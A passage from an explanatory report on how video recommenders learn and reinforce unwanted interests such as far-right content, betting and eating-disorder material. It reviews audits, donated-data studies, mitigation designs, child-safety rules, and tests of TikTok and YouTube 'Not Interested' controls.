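In the first simulation, this user picks at random from what the system offers, like a simple test account. After one far-right item, about 13% of the recommendations are far-right at the first step and about 17% at the twentieth. Far-right items make up 75 of the 600 items in the catalogue, or 12.5%, so their share of recommendations starts close to their share of the catalogue and then exceeds it. Items from both extremes become more common whatever the first item was, because a user who picks at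 random accepts niche items and comes to resemble the people who like them.

In the second simulation, users are more likely to pick items with higher utility. The baseline is what they would choose unaided from the whole catalogue. For example, if the utilities of all items add up to 100 for a user and those of the far-right items add up to 30, that user's unaided far-right share is 30%. Users who start with a centrist item now rarely see or choose anything extreme. On average, users in every group consume less extreme content than they would unaided.

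Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the audits and the panels can both be right, and that an audit whose accounts accept every recommendation can give a greatly exaggerated picture of where ordinary users end up, but it doesn't show that YouTube works this way. The researchers tried only one set of parameters, and users' tastes in the model never change, so it can't produce the drift that Kalimeris and colleagues studied.

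The model also provides little reassurance about people who want the material, because a feed can show them a lot of it and still count as reducing their exposure. In the simulation, users who prefer far-right content still get roughly as much of it as users who pick at random.

The protection also depends on the content being niche. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that harmless niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry, might behave the same way. Users may have no such protection from sexualised or weight-loss videos with a wide audience. Choice also protects people less on TikTok than on a page that lists 20 videos, because TikTok plays one video at a time and users have to see the start of it before they can reject it.

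### Accounts that copy real people

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested YouTube itself by combining real viewing histories with automated accounts, which they call counterfactual bots. They chose 125 people from a Nielsen panel that ran from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 93 were far-right viewers. Such viewing made up only about 1% of the available histories, so a random sample would have contained too few of them.

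For each person, four signed-in accounts replayed the person's first 60 videos. One account then continued with the person's next 60. Another always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar, the list beside the current video. The other two chose at random, one from the top 30 in the sidebar and one from the top 15 on the homepage. The difference in partisanship between the first account and each of the others is an estimate of how much the person's own choices added to what YouTube was recommending.

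On average, following recommendations led to less partisan viewing in all three cases. For the account that took the top sidebar video, the estimated gap was 0.029 points on the study's partisanship scale, plus about 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60. For someone who had watched 40 far-right videos and no other political ones, the gap was therefore about 0.15, or five times the 0.029 starting figure. The gap didn't change over the 60 steps. It was larger after a burst of far-right videos, which suggests that these bursts reflect a change in the person's interests rather than an overreaction by YouTube.

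These averages predict individual cases poorly. The statistical model explains only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so recommendations could have made viewing more partisan for some people even though they moderated it overall.

A second experiment measured forgetting time, the number of videos an account must watch after its viewing changes before its recommendations look like those of someone who never had the old interest. Accounts watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old interest within about 30 videos, however long the earlier history was. At the accounts' average of just under four minutes per video, that is nearly two hours of viewing. Homepage recommendations also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share were still far-right after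 90. The homepage changed more slowly for accounts with the longer history.

The homepage is a better test than the sidebar of how watch history affects YouTube's recommendations, because an account that is watching centrist news will probably get centrist suggestions in the sidebar whatever it watched before.

These results concern partisan news on desktop YouTube and do not carry over to self-harm videos on a phone app. The accounts could simply switch to 30 other videos, which someone in distress may find very hard. The accounts also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days of early 2023, and YouTube might respond differently to someone who watches at a normal pace.

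### Donated viewing histories

Researchers can also study phone apps through data donation, in which users request their viewing history from the platform and share it with them. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an analysis of histories from 347 TikTok users, which found that TikTok delivered personalised content 30% to 50% of the time and that likes and follows had the largest effect.

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Those with eating disorders got 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more videos promoting eating disorders, according to the abstract quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. TikTok's bias toward such videos was stronger for people with more severe symptoms and, according to the review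 *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, didn't depend on whether they had liked such videos.

This supports the audits' central finding, since real vulnerable users got far more of the relevant material. But their illness may lead them to watch such videos, so the comparison can't separate the recommender's effect from that of an existing interest. A 44-fold difference can also amount to few videos if people without eating disorders see almost none.

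The absolute numbers in *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) are indeed fairly low. Like the 2024 study, it covered 42 people with eating disorders, about 76% of whom had anorexia, so they may be the same people. TikTok delivered an average of 5,871 videos to each of them in a month, of which 39 promoted eating disorders. Such videos made up an average of 1.2% of a person's feed, with a median of 0.3% and a maximum of 20.2%.

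The person with the highest share of harmful videos didn't necessarily receive the largest number of them. Nobody received more than 157, so the person whose feed was 20.2% harmful received at most about 780 videos in total that month. For someone who scrolled through 10,000 videos, 157 harmful ones would be a share of 1.6%.

These shares are well below those in many test accounts, even though everyone in the study had an eating disorder. But the researchers identified videos by their hashtags, so they missed harmful videos without one. Roughly one in four of the videos they identified had hashtags for both recovery and promotion, and they left these out of the main analysis.

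People who received more videos about recovery also received more that promoted eating disorders (rank correlation 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much each person watched). In a separate sample of 250 recovery posts, half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder. A person looking for help may therefore give TikTok much the same signals as someone looking for ways to lose weight. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people in the UK with experience of disordered eating. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary, the interviewees described watching a single recovery video and then getting many harmful ones.

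The 2026 study found no link between exposure and symptom severity. But with 42 people, it had only an even chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, and a 9% chance of detecting a weak one of 0.1.

Meta can study real users' feeds without relying on data donations. Its researchers found that teenagers who regularly felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw more "eating disorder adjacent content", according to Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). tech360.tv's *Internal Meta Research Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content* reports that such posts made up 10.5% of what 223 of these teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for others in the study. The study surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and sampled their feeds over three months, according to 段 in the Taiwanese outlet cnyes. Meta's researchers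 stressed that they had found only a correlation and that some of the teenagers might have looked for such posts themselves, but the teenagers likely to be most vulnerable to this material still saw about three times as much of it.

### Randomised tests on real users

A randomised test can separate the recommender's effect from people's existing interests. The platform gives a randomly chosen group of users a different version of the recommender, then compares what they see or do with what other users see or do. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), which Ofcom commissioned, compares this method with others. It scores each from 1 to 10 on insight, resources, cost, validity and how easily others could standardise it. Randomised tests had the best balance of insight and resources, while sock puppets scored comparatively poorly.

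Howard and colleagues consider sock puppets most useful for a new account's first 10 to 20 interactions, because longer histories are hard to fake realistically. A strict 20-interaction limit would rule out most TikTok audits, including the one in which feeds took an average of 66 videos to adapt to gaming. The limit makes more sense for estimating what a typical user sees than for testing how a recommender responds. Howard and colleagues also suggest using a test account to check whether a system learns an unwanted preference.

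Outsiders can't change a platform's code, so they usually can't run randomised tests without its cooperation. Some tests would also be unethical, such as showing more self-harm videos to vulnerable users. A platform can more easily justify testing a reduction in exposure, as Facebook did when it demoted borderline videos for some users.

X is a partial exception because its users can choose between two feeds, which let Gauthier and colleagues randomly assign nearly 5,000 people to one or the other. They found that turning the algorithm on shifted political views, but turning it off did not. According to Bocconi University, a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. The X experiment helps to explain that result. People can keep following accounts they found through an algorithm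 after it is turned off, so a test that only turns it off can miss an effect that has already happened.

### When a low average hides heavy exposure

Even a perfectly run randomised test can give the wrong impression if it reports only an average. Suppose an app has a million users. For 1% of them, 30% of the videos in their feeds encourage self-harm, while for everyone else the share is 0.1%. The company then tests a change to its recommender, with these invented results:

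| | Share of users | Harmful share before | Harmful share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily exposed users | 1% | 30% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average | | 0.40% | 0.35% |

The average falls by about an eighth, which the company might announce as making the app safer, even though the 10,000 people who were already seeing the most self-harm videos now see more. If they watch 90 videos a day, roughly the TikTok median that Xue and colleagues cite, they go from seeing 27 harmful videos a day to between 31 and 32. Before the change, the average user saw roughly one harmful video every three days.

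If an audit of this app found a 30% harmful share, that figure would be accurate for heavily exposed users but 75 times the average user's share of 0.4%. A panel that measured the average correctly could still miss the people most at risk. Real exposure can be at least this uneven, as it was among viewers of extremist channels in 2020.

The company could avoid the mistake by reporting how many users are above some level, such as 20 harmful videos a day, and by analysing the heavily exposed users separately. It should identify them from their viewing before the test begins, because the change being tested could affect who counts as heavily exposed. Outside researchers have more trouble finding these users. A random sample of 100 users of this app has a 37% chance of including none of them, but a test account can imitate one on its first day.

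## Designs that avoid learning or serving unwanted preferences

A video company that wants to stop encouraging Marta's interest in betting could remove betting videos from the pool its app recommends from. It could also stop learning from her reactions to them, rank them lower in her feed, or change what the whole system is optimised for. Most of these designs need software that recognises betting videos, so they won't work in a fully content-agnostic recommender.

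### Keeping items out of recommendations

A platform can delete harmful items, or it can leave them up and never recommend them. Meta's *Recommendation Guidelines*, published in August 2020, holds recommendations to certain standards that posts themselves don't have to meet, because people don't choose the accounts behind recommended posts (Rosen, 2020). X's *Our approach to recommendations* describes a similar rule that keeps some posts out of push notifications and the home feeds of people who don't follow the author, though followers can still see them. Marta follows old friends who post betting tips, so she would keep getting those tips under this rule.

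Large-scale removal can make harmful videos less common. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found that a 2025 crackdown cut the prevalence of potentially harmful teen videos, including sexualised and self-harm content, by more than 75% on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai. But 11% of the videos it studied used coded language, and 23% contained added noise to evade detection. Up to 96% were still accessible a month later.

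Making problematic items rarer does not stop the recommender from learning a user's interest in them. In the simulation by Kalimeris and colleagues, the chance of recommending a problematic item kept rising even when the catalogue held only a tenth as many. Only removing these items completely brings that chance to zero, and even then match predictions could still sustain Marta's interest.

Exclusion also works poorly against harm that depends on the viewer. Ordinary family footage of children breaks no rule, so a filter that judges each video separately will let it through. Meta could have excluded all videos showing children from recommendations, one of the options in the safety review before Reels launched. That would protect the children, but parents and young performers with innocent videos would lose most of their reach.

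### Changing what the system learns

An app could let Marta watch betting videos without adding those views to her profile. In the six-video example, after she has watched the match prediction and one video of betting tips, the other betting video scores 1.32 and the match highlights score 0.33. If the app ignores her view of the tips, betting still stays at the top of her list. The other betting video scores 0.82 because Dan and Finn watched both that video and the match prediction.

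To break that link, the app would have to ignore everyone's views of betting tips when it calculates similarity. The tips would then have no recorded audience, so the app could never recommend them, which amounts to excluding them from the catalogue. Leaving flagged items out of one person's profile weakens the loop but can't keep those items out of the feed. The app should also keep Marta's negative reactions, such as skipping a betting video, because they are useful information.

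Public evidence that platforms exclude signals in this way is scarce. The clearest example is a legal rule, Article 10 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, it has prohibited providers from entering "unlawful or harmful information" as keywords in users' interests, or turning it into user tags, as a basis for recommendations. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial amount for a large platform.

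The rule's wording suits a system that labels a user "interested in betting", but a matrix-factorisation profile can encode the same interest without keywords or tags. The rule also doesn't seem to have stopped such learning in practice. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, viewing the comments under harmful teen videos led to a 50% increase in harmful recommendations within 24 hours. The apps may have failed to classify the videos as harmful, or learned from the behaviour anyway.

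Some platforms already keep records that would make exclusion practical. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the number of seconds a person has spent viewing posts on each topic as one of the signals behind Facebook's feed. Such a system could stop counting viewing time for gambling or self-harm, although other signals might still reveal an interest in these topics.

Recommenders also learn from data that their own recommendations have shaped. If an app shows Marta mostly betting videos, its records of her consist mostly of reactions to betting, and a model trained on them may overestimate her interest in it. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes a method that adjusts for the system's earlier predictions, so that it can separate a recommendation's effect on a person's rating from the reason the system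 made that recommendation. This could correct a preference that exists mainly in the records. If Marta really is drawn to betting, the method wouldn't change that, and a more accurate estimate might even help the system show her more of it.

A platform can also learn more slowly from every reaction. Kalimeris and colleagues tried this in simulations by reducing the learning rate, which sets how far each reaction moves the profile, over time. One of their schedules starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after 20 steps and 1/3 after 40, and reaches 1/10 by the end of 200 steps. Profiles grew less, and recommendations stayed more varied, than with a constant rate.

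Slower learning only delays the loop, because the proof that the profile keeps growing holds for any positive learning rate. In the earlier example with one betting video and one gambling warning, betting's share of Marta's recommendations reached 99% after ten steps at β = 2. With a tenth of the learning rate, the share would be 66% after ten steps but 99% after a hundred. The app would also take ten times as long to learn a new interest of hers, such as gardening. Keeping the original rate for 20 steps and then reducing it would be too late in this example.

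The paper's per-feature rate is meant to slow learning only for interests that are already strong. The rate is 1 divided by the feature's current value, so a value of 2 gives a rate of 1/2, but a value of 0.1 gives a rate of 10. Applied literally, the formula would move Marta's profile from 0.1 to about 0.65 in one step and raise betting from 60% to 93% of her recommendations. A platform would at least need to cap the rate at its normal level. It could also set a permanently low rate just for features linked to gambling or self-harm, so that it would still learn about other interests, such as gardening, as fast as before.

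### Demoting content for one person

Kalimeris and colleagues report that changing a learning rate was infeasible in Facebook's live system, so they tested a simpler measure there. A classifier estimated the probability that each video contained borderline nudity. The researchers identified users whose viewing had averaged more than 25% such videos over a week. For those in the treatment group, they multiplied the ranking score of every borderline video by 0.1.

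Demotion by that factor works only if the first stage of the recommender has gathered enough material that isn't borderline. In the invented scoring example from X, one post scored 0.75 and another 0.40. If the first were borderline, multiplying its score by 0.1 would reduce it to 0.075 and rank it below the second. If every candidate were borderline, all the scores would shrink equally and the order would stay the same.

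The experiment lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in the treatment group and 37,000 in the control group. Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start. The treatment group then saw less and less of it relative to the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. The treatment group's overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

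This is stronger evidence than the simulations because it comes from real users and has a control group. It shows that a platform can reduce borderline viewing among heavily exposed people without necessarily losing engagement. It is weaker evidence that those people were better off, because people may watch near-nudity without wanting to like it or comment on it publicly. Replacing it with other videos could therefore raise interaction even if they enjoyed the feed no more than before. "Up to 2%" is the most favourable figure, and the paper doesn't give the average change or a confidence interval.

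Under the 25% threshold, someone who watches 90 videos a day would have to see more than 22 borderline ones a day for a week before the demotion began. That much exposure may be acceptable for mild nudity, but it would be far too much for videos that encourage suicide. A lower threshold would protect people sooner, but it would also affect more people who had merely been curious.

### When a harm penalty changes nothing

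A platform could instead change what its recommender optimises for. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes ranking for long-term user value, and notes that companies currently reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms, and reports that signals other than engagement have a lot of unrealised potential. It lists the quantity and quality of the data among the obstacles. For example, a platform can only occasionally ask Marta whether she is glad she watched a video, so it has much less data on this than on her viewing time.

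The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm. Chee and colleagues show that this can fail completely. Their recommender, which never shows harmful items itself, chooses a policy π to maximise

p_click(π) − λ · p_harm(π)

Here p_click is the probability that the user accepts a recommendation, p_harm is the probability that the user ends up with a harmful item, and λ is the weight on harm. Harm requires the user to reject the recommendations and then pick something harmful elsewhere. If q is the probability of a harmful pick after a rejection, then

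p_harm = (1 − p_click) · q

Substituting this into the objective gives

(1 + λq) · p_click − λq

If the user's tastes are fixed, q is a constant that the recommender can't affect. The objective is then the click probability multiplied by one constant, minus another. The policy with the most clicks maximizes this objective whatever the value of λ, so even a very large penalty for harm produces the same recommendations as no penalty.

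Once tastes can change, q depends on the policy. Suppose an app can show Marta either match predictions, which she accepts 80% of the time, or cooking videos, which she accepts 70% of the time. Let λ be 10. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| | Match predictions | Cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful pick after a rejection, if tastes are fixed | 5% | 5% |
| Objective | 0.80 − 10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 10 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.55 |
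| Chance of a harmful pick after a rejection, once tastes have adapted | 20% | 2% |
| Objective | 0.80 − 10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.70 − 10 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.64 |

A system that assumes fixed tastes chooses match predictions. A system that accounts for the change chooses cooking.

Chee and colleagues prove that a natural shortcut for finding the best policy can perform arbitrarily badly. The shortcut is to choose the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, calculate how those tastes would settle, and repeat. It can fail because each round ignores the penalty. Their own method calculates how a small change in the policy would affect both clicks and tastes. On action films, the shortcut led to harmful choices almost as often as a system that assumed fixed tastes. Their method led to fewer harmful choices than either and got slightly more clicks. On fantasy films, the shortcut did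 as well as their method.

The test used real ratings to create 100 users per genre, but their tastes changed according to the same model the method relied on, so the test measures the method's benefit assuming that model is right. The penalty's failure also depends on the assumption that the recommender never shows harmful items itself. On a platform where it sometimes does, a penalty can change the ranking even if users' tastes stay the same.

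### Penalising changes in taste

A harm penalty requires a list of harmful items. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) avoid the need for a list by penalising unusual changes in users' preferences. They first train a model on records of what users were offered and what they chose. The model infers each user's preferences and predicts how those preferences would change under a recommender that the platform hasn't yet deployed.

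They then need to decide which changes are acceptable. They treat two cases as relatively safe, one in which the person's original preferences never change and one in which preferences change as they would under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system maximises the sum of how engaging its recommendations are for the person's current preferences, for the original ones, and for those the person would have had after random recommendations.

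The researchers tested this on simulated users. The table shows the engagement that each system achieved when judged by each set of preferences.

| System | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

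The system that maximised long-term engagement did so by moving people toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by people's original preferences, its recommendations were worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper calls slight. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the system that maximised short-term engagement.

A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also scored the systems with their learned model. The model correctly ranked the penalised system first, but it gave the unpenalised long-term system a total of 8.91, when the true total was 6.33. A company that relied on such a model could overrate a manipulative recommender.

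For unwanted preferences, the main difficulty is choosing a safe course. The original preferences are a sensible baseline for a teenager who has never watched a dieting video, but not for someone who joins the app with an eating disorder, because the penalty would then discourage a change for the better. Random recommendations avoid some of this bias, but they reflect whatever is in the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

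### A guaranteed limit on unwanted items

Conformal risk control offers a formal guarantee without a model of how people change. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, use it to limit the share of recommended items that users flag as unwanted. The platform gives each item a score and recommends only items above a threshold τ. It then uses held-out records, the calibration data, to find the lowest threshold for which

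n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of users in the calibration data, R(τ) is their average share of unwanted items at that threshold, and α is the limit. If new users resemble those in the calibration data, their expected share of unwanted items is at most α. With 999 users and a limit of 1%, the platform must choose a threshold that brings the average in the calibration data down to about 0.9%. The small gap allows for the uncertainty of a finite sample.

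The theorem also requires that the unwanted share never increase as the threshold rises. The share can increase if a higher threshold removes harmless items and leaves the unwanted ones in a shorter list. The usual correction is to replace the share at each threshold with the highest share at any stricter threshold.

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, collected in April and May 2022. After filtering, the data covered 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than three million interactions. With lists of 20 recommendations, the share of unwanted videos stayed at or below the chosen limit in their main tests. Removing low-scoring videos without replacing them shortened the lists, and ranking quality fell sharply as the limit got stricter. Replacing them with videos the user had already watched and not flagged preserved more of that quality. But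 people sometimes flag a video only on the second viewing, and when the replacements included videos that users had skipped the first time, the share of unwanted videos exceeded the limit.

The method can fail when the recommender has learned an unwanted preference. If items are scored by predicted relevance, the unwanted ones may score highest. Raising the threshold would then remove everything else first, and the platform could meet the limit only by recommending nothing. De Toni and colleagues prove that such cases exist. A platform could avoid this by scoring items on the predicted chance that the user won't flag them.

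That score would still depend on what people flag. The analysis excluded the roughly 71% of Kuaishou users who flagged nothing, and more than 95% of the remaining users flagged at most one video in a hundred. Someone who compulsively watches betting videos, or an adult who enjoys a feed of children, would have an unwanted share of zero if they never flagged those videos.

The guarantee also applies only to the average across users. In the invented app where 1% of people had feeds that were 30% self-harm content, the average share was 0.40%, so the app would meet a 0.5% limit without changing anything. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each user with enough data, which would help people who flag often but not those who rarely flag.

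### Platforms' policies and the rules for children's feeds

Platforms have described policies for videos that are acceptable individually but harmful in large numbers. In November 2023, YouTube announced that, for teenagers in the United States, it would limit repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain bodies, fitness levels or weights, or that show social aggression. TikTok (2021) described mixing different kinds of content into the feed to interrupt repetitive patterns. Meta's *Lowering distribution of problematic content* describes demoting clickbait and other low-quality material on Facebook, partly in response to surveys.

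Spreading out similar videos doesn't necessarily keep their share of the feed low. A rule against showing two sad videos in a row would still allow them to fill half the feed. They sometimes did in Amnesty's 2025 test of TikTok, despite whatever dispersal TikTok was applying at the time.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which cover what recommender systems learn from. Under these guidelines, platforms should prioritise explicit signals, such as chosen topics, surveys and reports. They should use implicit signals, such as viewing time, only after assessing whether this is in the child's best interests. Recommenders shouldn't use behavioural data from outside the platform, or data so extensive that it captures all or most of what a child does on the platform.

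Under the guidelines, platforms should also avoid recommending content to children that could put them at risk, particularly if they see it repeatedly. Examples include dieting, unrealistic beauty standards, and content that glorifies or trivialises mental-health problems. This applies even to items that users or moderation tools have flagged but nobody has yet checked. That protects children before the check, but it also lets a group of hostile users temporarily suppress a harmless video by reporting it.

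Relying on explicit signals would make it harder for a recommender to act on a moment's hesitation, but it would also leave the system with far less data. A teenager who wants extreme dieting videos could still ask for them, so children also need the limits on risky content. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will use them as a reference when it assesses compliance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*.

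The UK's approach focuses on what platforms show. In May 2024, Ofcom proposed that platforms filter the most harmful content out of children's feeds and make other harmful content less prominent. The final code of April 2025 was stricter. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* that platforms must take a "precautionary" approach and can't limit themselves to content already flagged as harmful. Ofcom's *Draft consolidated protection of children code for user to user services* explains that a company that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the corresponding legal duties. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the code closely and less reason to look for better measures.

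China's rules for minors are even broader and bar platforms from recommending anything that could lead children to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop harmful tendencies. China also encourages platforms to space out similar content for users of all ages.

### Errors, recovery videos and who decides

Nearly all of these measures depend on software that misclassifies many videos. In the TikTok audit by Jamie and colleagues, the language model had an F1 score of about 65% for harmful mental-health videos, which combines the share of harmful videos it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If both were 65%, then for every 100 harmful videos, a filter would miss 35 and mistakenly remove 35 harmless ones.

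A classifier error in a filter can hide a video from everyone, while an error in personal demotion moves it down in some people's feeds. Classifier errors are also fairly unlikely to make Facebook's method select the wrong people. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless videos, a person who sees no borderline videos will appear to have seen about 3%, far below the 25% threshold. The method will still demote some harmless videos for the people it selects. For suicide content, a platform may reasonably accept many false alarms because missing a video can do so much harm.

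The errors are a bigger problem when they affect people looking for help. Jamie and colleagues suggest that TikTok treats supportive and harmful mental-health videos as one interest. When their accounts avoided the whole topic, TikTok showed them fewer videos about it, but about the same proportion of those videos were harmful. Demoting mental health as a topic would probably have the same effect, and would take away supportive videos along with harmful ones.

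Recovery videos excluded from recommendations are still available to people who search for them or follow their creators. Jamie and colleagues propose treating a search for help as relevant to safety when ranking videos, and the EU guidelines ask platforms to direct children who search for harmful material to support services and helplines. But Griffiths and colleagues found that many posts about recovering from an eating disorder could also reinforce the illness, so better labels can't fully separate recovery videos from harmful ones. Some patients may be better off with less of both in their feeds, and a clinician could judge that better than a platform could.

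It is also debatable whether companies should decide what people ought to want. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports that platforms have often been disappointed to find that users feel fairly positive about content the company considers sensitive. Platforms may have other reasons to limit this content, such as pressure from advertisers and politicians, and they often target it indirectly and present the decision as serving users' preferences. This power can extend beyond limiting harmful content. The Chinese rules that ban harmful interests from user profiles also direct platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations".

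Leaving the ranking alone is also a decision about what people see, because someone chose to reward viewing time. Platforms can ask adults which lawful material they want recommended. Meta's 2020 guidelines were meant to keep potentially sensitive recommendations from people who hadn't explicitly said they wanted them. Marta could decide on a calm morning whether she wants to see betting content, and the app could stick to her decision when she lingers on a match prediction at night. Asking would be wrong for the adult drawn to children, because the children's interests take precedence over the viewer's.

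Platforms should also be open about their reasons for adopting safeguards. Facebook's demotion of near-nudity was easy to defend because interaction went up. A company that justifies its safeguards only by user engagement will have no argument for keeping one that lowers engagement, even if that safeguard protects the people most at risk.

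## Whether users can make a feed unlearn an interest

If the platform adopts none of these designs, Marta has to get the betting videos out of her feed herself. She can skip them, tell the app she isn't interested, or look for a setting that reduces them. Two studies from 2026 tested how well such efforts work, one using TikTok's own controls and the other using software that reorders YouTube's recommendations before the user sees them.

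### Skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments in the TikTok app in March and April 2025. They started with one seeded account for each topic. Over the first 200 videos, sports betting made up 44.5% of the betting account's feed, cooking 44.5% of the cooking account's and fitness 38% of the fitness account's. The feed of a new account that skipped every video was 8.5% cooking, 1.5% fitness and 1.5% betting.

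The researchers then cloned the cooking account by giving new accounts the same viewing history, and had pairs of clones react to cooking videos in different ways.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking share of the next 200 videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Cooking videos made up 4.75% of the videos shown to accounts that used "Not Interested", a share statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no history. Each account saw only nine or ten cooking videos, so it pressed the button only about ten times.

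These accounts watched each video before rejecting it, so TikTok received a positive signal followed by a negative one. This is similar to Marta watching a betting video and regretting it. Pressing the button immediately might work even better, but the researchers didn't test that.

The statistical test pools each pair's videos and treats them as 400 independent observations. If videos within a feed are slightly alike, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.02, they provide about as much information as 80 independent videos. The difference between watching and "Not Interested" would still be significant at the 99% level the researchers used, but skipping would no longer differ significantly from either.

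The main experiment provides better evidence because it repeated the comparison between skipping and "Not Interested" five times for each topic. Half of the accounts then resumed watching the topic for another 200 videos, while the others kept skipping or rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that resumed watching saw significantly more videos on the topic than the one that didn't.

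| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Not Interested" beat skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. With the same slight clustering, chance alone would produce about two such results, so the button's advantage is probably real. But all five runs for a topic used clones of the same account, so the experiment covers only three viewing histories.

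Relapses were also less common after "Not Interested" (5 of 15) than after skipping (11 of 15). This evidence is weaker, because even if the runs were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 15.

Under the study's definition, a feed can relapse even if the topic makes up only a small share of it. If the account that kept rejecting betting saw four betting videos in 200, the account that resumed watching would need to see at least 15 in 200, or 7.5% of its feed, to count as a relapse. A rise to 14 would not count.

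It is also unclear whether TikTok kept a record of the old interest or learned it again. To find out, the study would have needed to compare the relapsing accounts with new accounts that were watching the topic for the first time. If the relapsing accounts' feeds had filled with the topic faster, some trace of the interest must have survived. The study also had no accounts that stopped pressing the button and only skipped the topic, so it can't show whether betting would return to Marta's feed if she didn't watch it.

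Betting videos may have returned less often because TikTok restricts gambling content, or because such videos are rare. An account can't resume watching them if the app doesn't show it any. This would protect Marta while she scrolls, but she could still search for betting tips, which the test accounts didn't do at this stage.

The accounts had a harder task than real users in one respect. They didn't take up another interest, so TikTok had no obvious replacement for the rejected topic. Northeastern University (2026) reports that Levi Kaplan still recommends using the button over swiping past videos, but warns that unwanted content may continue to dominate some people's feeds.

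### Earlier tests of YouTube's buttons

Two older studies disagree about how well YouTube's "Not interested" button works. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos from white-nationalist, antitheist, left-wing or right-wing channels, then made 40 attempts to remove the topic, all by the same method. "Not interested" reduced the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average. Deleting videos from the watch history reduced it by 77%, "Don't recommend channel" by 49%, and watching neutral news by 38%. When accounts only refreshed the page, the share rose by 32%.

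None of these actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video, which YouTube says it bases mainly on the video that is playing.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a 2022 experiment by the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with real users. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing, depending on random assignment. The researchers checked how often YouTube recommended videos too similar to those the person had rejected. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* found that "Not interested" prevented 11% of these recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel", the most effective control, prevented 43%.

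The accounts used by Liu and colleagues rejected every video they found on one topic and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose and kept watching YouTube, possibly including similar videos. The 88% is therefore closer to what a determined user could achieve, and the 11% to what happens in ordinary use. The 88% is also less precise because it comes from five accounts per topic, with ten recommendations each. With only five pairs of before-and-after figures, the exact two-sided version of the test Liu and colleagues used can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so their significant results must depend on an approximation or a one-sided test.

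Mozilla's volunteers complained that topics they had rejected returned to their YouTube recommendations. "Eventually it always comes back," one said. A volunteer removed a video about a bizarre medical case from their watch history, and YouTube was still recommending similar videos three months later.

### Rearranging YouTube's recommendations from outside

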